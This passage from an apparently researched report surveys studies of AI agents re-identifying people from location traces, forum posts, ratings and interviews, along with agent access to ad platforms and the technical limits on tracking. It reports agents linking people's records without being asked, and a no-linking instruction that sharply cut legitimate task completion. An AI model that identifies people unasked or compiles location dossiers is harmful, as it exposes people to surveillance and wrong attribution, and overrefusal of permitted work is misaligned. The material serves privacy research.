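| Only a household | 2 | 0 | 2, both correct | 0 |
| Neither | 16 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 14 |

The agents correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be identified (72%), or 42% of all 43, and gave one wrong name. Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 in model fees and took 17 minutes, and the team finished all 43 in a day by running four at a time.

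The agents missed people far more often than they misnamed them. In two of the five cases where they wrongly gave no answer, they had found the right name but lacked the evidence to settle on it. Even a household answer reveals a surname, and 22 of the 24 answers naming a person or a household pointed to the right household. In one of the two errors, the agents matched a name to the wrong address, and in the other they inferred the wrong house number from the positions.

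### How far the sample goes

The percentages are rough because the sample is so small. The system was right about 18 of the 19 names it gave, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) of about 75% to 99%. It found 18 of the 25 people, with an interval of about 52% to 86%.

These intervals also apply to a broker's file only if the volunteers resemble the people in it, which is doubtful because the team recruited whoever was convenient. Of the 43 volunteers, 33 were named on an employer's website and 19 were listed in a public residential register. The agents identified people in the register more easily than people with few traces online.

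Housing affects how easily people can be identified as much as visibility does. A position accurate to a few metres can identify a house but not a flat within a building. A house address narrows the search to one family, and the workplace can often distinguish the adults. The address of a large block may narrow it only to a hundred people. The sample contained 21 people in single-household buildings and 22 in buildings with several households. Most people in Switzerland live in apartment buildings, so the volunteers were probably easier to identify than the Swiss population as a whole. Thees and colleagues do not report success rates by housing type, so the 72% cannot be adjusted for a city of apartment blocks.

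The system also used official Swiss records to identify the type of building at an address. Many other countries have similar records, according to the researchers, but not every country lets the public look up who lives where. Agents would presumably find fewer names in countries that keep residents' addresses private.

The simulated traces made the early part of the job easier in some ways, because they all came from one generator that placed regular clusters around the home and workplace. Real traces can be much sparser, as in the free sample that *L'Echo* received, and many would not show a workplace. But real traces also include genuine visits to sports clubs and restaurants, which might help an agent choose between two candidates.

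Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with the 5% of drivers that Krumm named in 2007. Krumm counted every driver in his study, so the fairer comparison is 42%, which is still about eight times his rate. The comparison doesn't show how much of that improvement is due to AI agents, because far more information about people is online now than in 2007. The researchers did not test a human analyst or a conventional program on the same 43 traces. They also ran the agents only once on each trace, so they could not tell whether the agents would give the same answers again.

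No one appears to have repeated the experiment on location data since June 2026. Newer models outperform the one the team used, so a repeat might well produce a higher rate.

### Forum accounts and film ratings

Other teams did compare agents with older methods, although they used text or ratings rather than locations. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave agents a summary of what each person had written. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per person.

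The team also built a system to match profiles between two large collections. At its best, it correctly identified 68% of the findable people (recall), and 90% of its answers were right (precision). The best method without language models found almost nobody. Thees and colleagues had 72% recall at 95% precision.

When the system had to match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, its recall was about 55% at 90% precision, compared with 0.1% for the older method. When it had to match Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall was 8.5% overall, but 48% for people who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places.

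The older method did so badly partly because it cannot interpret free text. Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each professional profile to a list of 332 possible attributes, such as cities and programming languages, before the method could compare them. Their results are good evidence that language models make this kind of matching possible with free text, but weaker evidence about location traces, which are already lists of numbers that ordinary programs handle well. The forum users had also once chosen to make their identities public, so they may have been easier to find than people trying to hide.

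*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer contest between an agent and the older method on the Netflix ratings, the kind of data the older method was designed for. In each trial, the agent received a few of one subscriber's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person's record among 1,000. Given ratings for only two films, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the older method.

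That gap slightly overstates the agent's lead. The older method scored 56.0% when it tolerated date differences of up to 14 days, but the researchers had shifted the dates by as much as 21. With a 21-day tolerance, it reached 60.2%. A second agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4.5, averaged only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With four or more films, every method exceeded 90%. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only plain-language instructions, whereas an expert had to design and tune the older method. None of these matches produced a name either, since the agents were only linking one unnamed record to another.

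### Interviews with the names removed

Several teams have tried to identify people in the same set of real interviews. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists, after removing names and other identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work. Lermen and colleagues judged that they had identified nine of 33 scientists correctly and two wrongly. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists. The teams kept the identities secret, so nobody knows how many of the same people they identified.

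The newest of these studies, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026), searched for all 1,250 people and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is far below the rates in the scientist studies, which concentrated on interviews that described particular research projects. The 43 matches may also include errors, because Wen and Li counted a match if the agent returned the same person in at least three of four runs, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The agent's initial searches produced 72 candidates for this test, and only 42 passed. The remaining match came from a different kind of search. A single run can therefore be a poor guide, which is a reason for caution about the single runs in the Swiss experiment.

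To measure accuracy, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person 47% to 48% of the time, and two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Some models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because a professor's research topic fits fewer people than an actor's credits do.

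### Linking people without a request

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues created 60 pairs of ten-record tables. In each pair, one table contained identified people, the other was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In the harmless version of the test, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 still identified the person in both tables in 46 of the 60 cases. The older OpenAI model o4-mini did so in 24 and GPT-5 in eight.

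When the user openly asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 succeeded in 55 cases and GPT-5 in 51.

The tests made linking easy because the tables were tiny. The researchers also designed the questions to require both tables, which may have encouraged the agents to match rows. The results are good evidence that some models link people as a by-product of routine work, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

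With advertising data, a retailer might give an agent its customer list and a purchased location file and ask where to open its next shop. While answering, the agent could match customers' home addresses to phones, giving the retailer named location traces it had not requested. None of these experiments used a broker's file, though two-thirds of Ko and colleagues' pairs shared at least some details about places or times.

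When the user named a target and asked the agent to find that person in a set of records, GPT-5 refused in five of 20 cases if the records contained places and times, but in only one of 20 if they contained personal habits. The researchers suspect that safety training makes models more likely to treat a request as surveillance when it combines a named person with locations. Claude 4.5 refused none of these requests.

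A standing instruction not to link records reduced unrequested linking to at most four cases in 60 for any model. But when the user named a target, the instruction also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Claude 4.5 completed from 99% to 45%. GPT-5 lost only about five percentage points. Wen and Li tried a similar instruction. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld a name, its search results had already contained the right one, so the name could remain in the records of the run even though the answer omitted it.

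### What a few dollars per person changes

The 43 Swiss attempts cost about $96, or a little over $5 for each correct name, excluding the price of the location data and the work of building the system. The test was small, and Thees and colleagues note that the websites their agents consulted limit automated access. They could not tell how much this would hinder a larger search.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured human performance on a related job, compiling facts about someone whose name and employer the investigator already has. The subjects were 30 consenting computer scientists. Human experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The most accurate version of the team's agent found about 96 facts, of which 93% were correct, so a typical profile contained six or seven errors. It took 21 minutes and cost under $3 per person.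 Agents are cheap mainly because they run unattended and a buyer can run hundreds at once.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. The agents matched the professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost, or $16 against nearly $300 according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. A full dossier cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

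The study suggests what a buyer of auction data could also learn about someone after linking a location trace to a name. It does not show that agents can make that link, because these agents knew whom they were investigating. One dossier revealed an affair, which the volunteer had thought well hidden, by showing that two relationships overlapped. Location records could make such a discovery easier.

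Paleka and colleagues call the disappearing protection practical obscurity, a term from US law for the partial privacy people have when public information about them is scattered and takes too much work to collect. Location data has had a similar protection, since a buyer needed a reason to spend hours on one phone among millions. The $4 million that the Denver group spent, which also had to cover the data, would pay for about 1.8 million attempts to name a phone's owner at $2.24 each. An attempt on each of the 12,313 devices that journalists found near military sites in Germany would cost less than $28,000. A buyer with that budget no longer has to choose targets in advance and can look through the names afterwards.

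### Wrong names across a million devices

If a buyer ran the Swiss system on a million phones and got the same results as in the experiment, it would cost $2.24 million and produce about 419,000 correct names and 23,000 wrong ones. The accuracy would probably be lower in practice, because it depends on how many people in the file can be identified at all, and everyone else can only add wrong names.

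Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect, which in plain notation is:

share of names that are right = p × h / (p × h + p × m + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of people who can be identified. Of those people, the system names a share h correctly and a share m wrongly. Of everyone else, it names a share f. In the Swiss experiment, h was 72% and m was zero. The system named one of the 18 volunteers whom public sources could not single out, so f was about 5.6%.

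| Share of a million phones whose owners can be identified | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right | Fees per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, as in the Swiss sample | 419,000 | 23,000 | 95% | $5 |
| 20% | 144,000 | 44,000 | 76% | $16 |
| 5% | 36,000 | 53,000 | 41% | $62 |

The system performs equally well in every row, but most of the names in the last row are wrong. The numbers are only illustrative because f is estimated from a single error. The 95% interval for f runs from about 1% to 26%, so the last row could have roughly 9,000 to 245,000 wrong names.

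A system that gave only high-confidence names would be more accurate. In the six strongest set-ups that Wen and Li tested, 18% to 45% of all the names that the agents suggested were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names that the agents marked as high-confidence. The other 3% to 11% of high-confidence names were wrong, and those people had an unusually visible presence online.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about an attacker's prospects when few people can be identified. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision. To be that precise, it could make only about one false match per million accounts. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to support the estimate. If it made no false matches among them, the true rate could still be as high as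 six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of its answers would be right.

Someone could check the names, but that would bring back the labour the agents had saved. At ten minutes each, checking the roughly 442,000 names in the table's first row would take one person about 37 years of full-time work. An agency or private group that only wants a list of people to watch may skip this check, and people listed by mistake would have a stranger's clinic visits and nights away recorded under their names.

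## What an agent with web and ad-platform access could reproduce

Researchers have tested agents mainly on matching names to records. The Denver group also had to buy its data, identify the relevant phones and interpret their movements. A group with an ad account could then have targeted those phones with ads. Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI agent doing all of this. The evidence for what an agent could do comes from experiments on single steps and from the ad platforms' documentation.

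| Step | Who has done it | What AI has done | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the data | The Denver group, government agencies, journalists, hackers | In the experiments, researchers supplied the data | Price, a contract with a seller, or admission to auctions as a bidder |
| Cleaning it | Brokers and their customers | Agents coped with errors and gaps in simulated traces | Visits that no app recorded |
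| Choosing devices | The Pillar, police and agencies using Webloc | Little need for AI, since ordinary software can search by place and time | A file that covers the right place and time |
| Naming people | The Pillar, reporters | Agents named 18 of 43 Swiss volunteers correctly and one wrongly | Blocks of flats, private address records, people with few traces online |
| Interpreting movements | The Denver group, Tucson police | Models inferred personal traits from ads and phone contents | A position does not show what someone did there |
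| Following up through ads | Vines on test phones, Discover-Tech to deliver spyware | Agents can create campaigns and read reports | Account checks, minimum audience sizes, the need to know a phone's ID |

### Cleaning, choosing and interpreting

Companies had automated most of the work of cleaning the data and selecting phones before language models arrived. CBP's provider filtered out duplicate and fraudulent records, and Webloc lists the phones in an area on request. An agent that writes code could presumably do much the same with a raw file. This would mainly help a group that has the data but no licence for such a product. In the Swiss experiment, the agents handled the errors and gaps that Thees and colleagues had built into the traces. A broker's merged file is probably harder to handle, because it doesn't show which source each record came from.

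Language models help more with interpretation, which used to need a person who could look at a list of places and guess what they meant. The closest tests used other kinds of data. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used more than 435,000 ads recorded by a browser plugin that 891 Australian Facebook users had installed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, guessed the user's traits from each browsing session and combined those guesses into a profile. On traits such as party preference, education and employment, it did better than guesses based on census figures and at least as well as human judges. The human judges cost 223 times as much and took 52 times as long, and much stronger models have come out since.

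Facebook chooses ads partly by what it has inferred about a person, so the model was partly recovering Facebook's own inferences. An advertiser can't normally do this, because it sees reports on its own ads and not all the ads that one person receives.

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, used data closer to what an SDK could collect. They built an app that imitates how an advertising company might use a language model, and 465 people ran it on their own phones. Depending on the permissions each person gave, the app sent the model up to 5,000 contacts, 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, ten photos and the phone's current location. They report that the model could often make accurate and invasive inferences about the users and people close to them. They ran open-weight models on a handful of processors and expect real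 data companies to do better.

Neither team gave its model weeks of positions like those in a broker's file. Such a file would also limit what even a very good model could conclude. In the invented example of the office worker's Tuesday, a model could look up the clinic's address and suggest that she was a patient, but the row would look the same if she had gone to collect a friend. More weeks of data might settle it. A model might also write a confident summary that hides the doubt, as The Pillar's article did.

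### Agents in ordinary ad accounts

Since late 2025, the large ad platforms have been opening their systems to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. PPC Land (2026) gives the dates for Google and Meta and for Amazon's closed test, and Despins (2026), an Amazon Ads vice president, announced Amazon's wider release.

| Platform | Open to agents since | Can the agent change campaigns? | What the agent can read |
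|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ads | October 2025 | No | Budgets, status and performance figures |
| Amazon Ads | November 2025 in a closed test, February 2026 more widely | Yes | Campaign reports |
| Meta | April 2026, and July 2026 for any developer with a Meta app | Yes | Spending, views and clicks, with breakdowns by age, gender and platform |

X also runs an official server with 23 tools for reading campaign data and for creating and managing campaigns.

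None of this gives the agent more access than the person it works for. According to Google's documentation, when its server uses Google sign-in, every request runs under the identity of the person who signed in, so an agent can read only what that person could already read. Google's current server has three tools, which list the accounts the user can reach, describe the available data fields, and run queries. The project behind the connection also needs an approved level of access to Google's ads system.

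Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists tools that let an agent build a campaign, choose whom it targets and upload a hashed customer list, which Meta can match against its users. The agent can then read the resulting audience's size, status and type, but none of the listed tools shows who is in it. In *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, Levitan and Patel (2026) describe breakdowns by age, gender and platform, and do not mention any by device or street.

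That is far coarser than the 8-metre targeting and app-by-app reports that Vines got from his DSP. An agent with a similar DSP account could set up ads for many places and check the reports, which was the tedious part of his work. The agent would still need the phone's ID first.

Campaign totals protect people's privacy only when they cover enough people. When the Facebook researchers' ads reached an audience of one, the campaign's total described that person. Minimum audience sizes therefore matter more here than report format. Google's *Data Platform Policies* forbid advertisers from supplying a segment that identifies fewer than 100 users, and LinkedIn now enforces its minimum of 300. The same limits would apply to an agent as to a person.

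The platforms have added controls for agents. New campaigns on Meta start paused, and the user's AI application asks for confirmation before one goes live. An advertiser can also set rules that restrict an agent to reading reports or make it ask for approval. Anyone managing ads for other businesses has to submit their app for review. In Amazon's internal tests, agents often took inefficient or risky routes, such as pulling far too much data, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s MCP server could give it a larger foothold*. Amazon now offers them ready-made tools for common tasks.

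Most of these controls protect an advertiser from its own agent. They would do little to stop an advertiser who wanted the agent to find out where someone goes. Augustine Fou, an ad fraud researcher, similarly warned that agents can still act for people with bad incentives, PPC Land reports.

### Agents that deal with many sellers

An agent connected to Meta can buy only Meta's ads. In October 2025, a coalition of companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a common language for buying from many sellers that runs on top of MCP. AdCP (2026) describes tools that an agent calls on publishers' ad servers to find ad space, buy it and track delivery. PPC Land explained at the launch that buyers can describe an audience in plain language instead of working through each platform's targeting menus. According to the Agile Brand Guide, one such request can go to every connected seller, and the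 protocol can also carry a company's own customer segments.

The agent gets offers, prices and delivery figures from all this. It doesn't receive bid requests, since AdCP works above the auction.

Wide use of AdCP might reduce the amount of auction data. Digiday suggests that agents could trade whole audience segments instead of bidding on each ad view, which would leave less reason to broadcast a description of every person. The analytics firm DataBeat has reportedly found 86% fewer auctions when AI agents do the buying. But the sellers would still know who was in the segments they sold, and a broker could still buy location data from SDKs.

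The IAB Tech Lab, the standards body behind OpenRTB, has put agents inside the auction with its Agentic Real Time Framework, which became final in August 2026. According to PPC Land, a company such as a fraud checker or data provider packages its program in a container, a sealed bundle of software, which the exchange runs in its own data centre. During each auction, the exchange sends the program part of the bid request. The program proposes a change, such as an extra audience segment or a different price, and the exchange decides whether to accept it. According to IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?*, the programs run inside the exchange because calls to several outside agents would take longer than the whole auction.

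These programs could not carry out a request such as finding out where a person lives, although they are called agents. The framework's own example specifies half a processor core and 256 megabytes of memory, too little for a capable language model. The exchange that ran one company's bidding software this way gives a time limit of under five milliseconds.

It does read data about individual people, which the MCP connections in the table above are not designed to offer. Two rules in the framework limit the risk. The exchange chooses which fields to send and should remove private details first, and the program cannot connect to outside systems unless both companies agree on an exception. A data company whose program follows these rules could briefly see a phone's location but could not keep a copy. How well these rules work will depend on the exchanges, and neither company inspects the sealed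 program while it runs. An exchange that adopts the framework can still send complete requests to outside bidders.

### What a bidder gets

Bidders, unlike ordinary advertisers, receive the bid requests themselves. Through software they build, they get what Google calls a "constant stream" of available ad space. An agent could probably help write that software, but it could not sign the contract. Google's *Authorized Buyers Program Guidelines* require bidders to verify their identity and accept up to one audit a year. Google also bans them from selling the data, from keeping individual records for more than 18 months, and from using an advertising ID to identify a person without explicit consent.

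The rules on reusing request data are looser than Google once suggested. In a reply to Senator Wyden, Google wrote that bidders generally had to use the data "solely to bid into the exchange or frequency capping" (limiting how often a person sees an ad). The May 2026 guidelines let a bidder use the data to build user profiles for its own advertising if the seller allows it. In Europe the bidder must have won the auction, but elsewhere it only needs to have made a valid bid, so it can lose and still add the person to its profiles.

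Running costs are another barrier. Even established DSPs turn away many bid requests because evaluating them all would cost too much, so they see only a sample of the market. A small group with an AI agent could afford to evaluate far fewer, and would be more likely to buy auction data from a broker, as the Denver group did.

These checks did not keep out Discover-Tech or the DSP behind Patternz, but both were companies with staff, servers and some standing in the ad industry. An agent does not provide these to its user.

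### Whether data or analysts were scarce

If lack of access to data was holding people back, agents change little. Everyone who identified a phone's owner from commercial records first had to obtain the records. An agent that can name a phone's owner for a few dollars still needs a trace to work from, and an ordinary ad account doesn't provide one because it comes with no archive to search. Products that search this data by place, such as Webloc, did so without language models.

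There is also good evidence that analysts were scarce. Thees and colleagues describe large-scale re-identification as having been a "labour-intensive task confined to skilled analysts". Data was sometimes surprisingly easy to get. *L'Echo* got its records as a free sample, and local police could afford Fog Reveal. The sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, paid for Tangles and Webloc but hardly used them. The roughly $90,000 it spent would pay for agents to examine about 40,000 traces at the Swiss experiment's cost per attempt. It may have had few suitable cases, so this is weaker evidence of an analyst shortage than it looks, but the office clearly didn't lack data.

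Both arguments are probably right, but about different people. Someone with only a laptop, an AI subscription and an ad account gains convenience and perhaps a dossier on a person they can already name, but not a record of where strangers have been. Those who already hold a large file of location data, such as brokers, intelligence agencies and the hackers who took Gravy Analytics' data, gain much more, because they no longer have to decide in advance which few phones an analyst should spend a week on. The Denver group was somewhere in between, since it could afford the records but needed bishops' help with the matching.

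If agents make the data easier to analyze, it might also become easier to get. A buyer with two analysts could make only limited use of a file on a million people. If agents can examine every trace in it, more buyers have a reason to pay for such files, and brokers have a reason to find more data to sell. This is speculation, and the effect could take years to show up in the market.

Measures that keep location records from being collected or sold work against agents as well as people, but the difficulty of finding and piecing together available information now offers much less protection.

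### Chatbots and agents as sources of ad data

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes trackers inside conversational AI services that send users' prompts, conversation titles and conversation links to outside companies that depend on advertising. A prompt can reveal more than a page address, since someone who asks a chatbot how to tell their wife about a bankruptcy is probably going through one. Like SDKs, these trackers bypass the auction. It is unclear whether conversations also end up in bid requests.

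ChatGPT now shows ads. OpenAI says it doesn't give advertisers users' conversations or the memories ChatGPT keeps about them. But advertisers can install an OpenAI script on their sites that reports page views and purchases to OpenAI. Kochar and colleagues cite observations on Android phones suggesting that OpenAI could link this activity to a signed-in user's account, or to a device if the user is signed out. This would let OpenAI follow people across websites, as Google and Meta already do.

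Agents also spread data by passing tasks on. In one of Kochar and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant reads the user's calendar and hands the job to a travel company's agent, which contacts a hotel's agent and a booking system. All three receive the user's name and dates, though the user dealt only with the assistant. Unlike a record of where a phone has been, a booking identifies a person by name and shows where they are going to be.

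Companies have started showing ads to the agents themselves. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues contacted 101,363 public MCP servers, the outside tools that agents call on, and found 226 that returned ads to test queries (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). They also found 173 ad networks that target agents, but only ten servers had descriptions that mentioned an ad network, so this business is still small.

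The ads depended on the query. When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads, but when they changed the topic, or asked about the same topic with an intention to buy, the overlap fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 65% of the ad links hid their destination, mostly behind an address belonging to the server's operator. An agent has to open such a link to find out where it leads, and it lacks the defences that browsers have against this kind of tracking. The operator can then record the question and the click, though it may not learn who asked if the request came from the AI company's servers and carried no advertising ID.

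## Technical measures that could block these uses

A location record usually goes from a phone to an ad exchange or an SDK maker, then to a broker, and finally to an analyst or an AI agent. A measure on the phone affects every later step, while a measure at the AI model affects only that model's users.

### On the phone

Since April 2021 Apple has enforced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires an app to ask permission before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. Unless the app asks and the person agrees, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the phone's advertising ID. According to Rijo's *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (2026), the person's answer goes into the bid request as a code, and without the advertising ID a DSP can still bid based on the app or page but cannot match the request to a profile it holds.

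Skiera, Koschella and Kraft measured the effect in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*. According to 9to5Mac, they found that the share of US Apple users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. That is a drop of nearly 55 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the users who could previously be tracked.

Some of that has since reversed. PPC Land reports that, according to the measurement firm Adjust, 38% of people agreed when an app asked in early 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Adjust counts only people who let apps ask at all, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 17.9%.

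Even a modest rate of agreement matters for surveillance, because people decide app by app and every app with permission gets the same ID. If five apps each had an independent 38% chance of getting permission, 91% of phones would reveal their ID to at least one of them. The true share must be lower, since someone who refuses one app will probably refuse the next. But one app with permission is enough to put the phone in a broker's file, though with fewer positions than before.

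Apple can technically withhold the ID, but most of its other limits are rules that it has to enforce. It forbids fingerprinting, which means recognising a phone from a combination of details such as its model, language and settings. It also requires permission before an app shares data with brokers. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 UK iPhone apps from before and after the change. The apps could no longer collect the ID without permission, but they contained about as many tracking libraries as before, and many still gathered details that could be used for fingerprinting. Some apps broke Apple's rules by using a shared identifier computed on a server, where Apple can't see what is done with the data phones send.

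Competition regulators are pushing Apple to soften its tracking prompt, partly because Apple's own ads don't need one. In August 2026 Apple agreed with the German regulator to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording", as quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026). From iOS 27.2, apps in the EU may also ask again a year after a user refuses, according to Rijo's *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (2026). Both changes will probably lead more people to agree to tracking.

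Android has no such prompt for the advertising ID. Users can delete the ID, but they have to know it exists and find the setting. EFF recommends disabling the ID on both systems.

iOS and Android both require a separate permission for location, and a person can refuse it or share only an approximate position. Citizen Lab writes that Apple's App Tracking Transparency and, to a much lesser extent, Android's improved permissions have restrained access to location data, though it gives no figures. Collectors responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. When they can't get GPS data, they estimate the city from the IP address.

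An IP address can also help identify a phone. A home broadband connection often keeps the same address for a long time, so a broker could link records from one household even if every advertising ID were replaced with zeros. This link would be weaker than one based on an advertising ID because the whole household shares the address and the phone stops using it when its owner goes out.

Mike Yeagley, the military contractor, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that advertisers had heard the complaints about privacy and "just went deeper into the device". He said apps now collect revealing data themselves instead of leaving it to outside companies. He knows the trade well but offered no measurements. If he is right, the advertising ID matters less than it did in 2021 and location permissions matter more.

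### Removing identifiers at the exchange

An exchange can sell ad space without identifying the viewer, and Google already does so in some cases. According to its *European regulations overview and guidance*, Google removes user IDs, device advertising IDs and even shortened IP addresses from bid requests for non-personalised ads.

Since April 2026, US Google account holders have been able to ask for similar treatment through a setting called the RTB Control. According to PPC Land (2026), it removes user and device IDs and IP addresses from Google's bid requests, blocks cookie matching and reduces the browser description to its main version number. Google had to add the setting under the settlement of a 2021 lawsuit, in which users alleged that the company shared their personal information with thousands of companies despite promising not to. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26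 March 2026. CPM, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says Google launched the setting on 24 April and emailed every Gmail user in the US. Google must keep it for three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

The control is off by default. To turn it on, a person has to switch off the option that Google's help page calls "Help advertisers select ads for you". Few readers would guess from that name that the option concerns what Google tells hundreds of bidders about them.

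An expert for the plaintiffs assumed that 8.8% of account holders would use the control, or about 15 million of the estimated 169 million or more people covered. The judge found the calculation too speculative and offered to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers according to how many people actually used the control. They preferred to be paid immediately, which suggests they were not confident that many people would use it. MediaPost's *Google RTB Settlement Gains Final Approval* reports that she called the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent".

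EFF points out that the control works only for people who are signed in to a Google account or use a browser that allows third-party cookies. Someone who signs out and blocks those cookies for privacy therefore gets no protection from it.

The control also may not work as intended. Timothy Libert, a former Google privacy employee who founded the auditing company webXray, guessed that Google had rushed out the control without connecting it to the company's main ad settings, according to PPC Land. webXray had just found that 55% of more than 7,000 popular websites set advertising cookies after a visitor's browser had sent an opt-out signal. That audit tested a different signal, so it is only a reason for suspicion. Libert planned to test the new control next.

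Even a perfect control would cover only Google's auctions. Publishers usually offer the same ad space through many platforms, so when someone who has used the control opens a weather app, another exchange may still send out the phone's ID. To keep IDs out of brokers' auction data, every large exchange would have to make the same change and apply it by default.

### What rounding a position does

A Google spokesperson told MediaPost that the company already had "the strictest real-time bidding restrictions in the industry". The claim is most convincing for location. Google says it takes a device's location only from its IP address, never from GPS. It then widens the area until enough users share it and sends bidders the coordinates of the centre point, to no more than two decimal places.

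Each decimal place that an exchange removes makes the square ten times wider. The table uses the invented office worker's home position. The Swiss sizes for three and four decimal places come from Thees and colleagues, and the other sizes are scaled from those.

| Decimal places | Home position | Square at the equator | Square in Switzerland | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01214, 0.05312 | 1.1 × 1.1 m | 1.1 × 0.8 m | A spot finer than a phone can usually measure |
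| 4 | 0.0121, 0.0531 | 11 × 11 m | 11 × 8 m | A house |
| 3 | 0.012, 0.053 | 111 × 111 m | 111 × 76 m | A few buildings |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.05 | 1.1 × 1.1 km | 1.1 km × 760 m | A neighbourhood |
| 1 | 0.0, 0.1 | 11 × 11 km | 11 × 7.6 km | A town |

If coordinates had only two decimal places, they would locate the woman's clinic visit only to within a square of more than a square kilometre. Nobody could look up her address from them, so the agents in the Swiss experiment would have had no address to start from. But her home and office would still be in different squares, so a buyer who already knew where she lived and worked might pick out her trace, then learn which districts she visited and which apps she used. In the Japanese data, home and work squares about 500 metres wide singled out 68% of people. Google's squares have about five times that area at the equator, so the share would be lower,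 but nobody seems to have measured it.

Pixalate, a company that analyzes ad traffic, found that Google's advertising SDK accepted exact coordinates from apps and sent them on until Google removed the function in a version released in May 2022. This doesn't show that bidders received the coordinates. Removing the function was a stronger measure than a rule against using it, because app developers can no longer pass on an exact position through that SDK by mistake.

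Google's claim is weaker for IP addresses. According to its developer page, Google shares only a shortened address, which narrows a user down to a block of 256 addresses. But in 2026 the company began letting AdSense publishers send the full address, an option that is off by default, and PPC Land reports that full addresses already reached some bidders through Google Ad Manager. That report conflicts with the developer page, unless the page describes only the default.

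### Fewer bidders, better checked

Exchanges could also send each request to fewer companies. If an exchange with 200 bidders sent each request to 20 of them at random, a dishonest bidder would see a tenth of the requests, or ten a day from a phone that generated a hundred. That is more than the seven a day in the free sample from which *L'Echo* identified people. In practice the bidder would get more than a tenth of the requests it wanted, because bidders tell exchanges what they are looking for and the exchange would tend to send it those requests. Sending requests to fewer companies therefore helps mainly if the exchange also keeps out dishonest bidders.

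The best public figures on how exchanges check bidders come from a letter Google sent to US senators in 2021. Google said it had audited 40 bidders the year before, about 18% of those active, and found that none had broken the rule against using auction data for other purposes. It refused to name any bidders, citing confidentiality agreements, so nobody outside the company could check the result.

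If audits were random and continued at the 2020 rate, a company that stayed on Google's list for six years, as Discover-Tech did, would have had about a 30% chance of never being audited. An audit might have missed the problem anyway, since Discover-Tech ran real ads. Outsiders exposed both Discover-Tech and the company behind Patternz.

An auditor can examine a bidder's contracts and systems, but copying a bid request leaves no trace at the exchange. Google forbids bidders from selling auction data and from using its cookie-matching service to get around a reset ID. A bidder that receives an exact location may use it only for that bid and may not keep it afterwards. These rules give Google grounds to expel a company, but Google must first detect the violation.

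### Adding noise to published or sold data

Removing names from a location file does not protect people, because their movements can identify them. Disguising the coordinates and dates did not protect the Japanese dataset either. Thees and colleagues urge publishers to use methods with a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one person, however much else they know.

Differential privacy is the best-known guarantee of this kind. Its version for locations, geo-indistinguishability, moves every recorded position by a random distance in a random direction. For any two true places a distance d apart, and for any position in the published file:

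probability of publishing it from one place ≤ e^(ε × d) × probability of publishing it from the other

A smaller ε means more noise. If ε is 2 per kilometre, the usual method moves each point by 1 kilometre on average. For two houses 100 metres apart, the factor is only 1.2, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from one published point about which house the phone was in.

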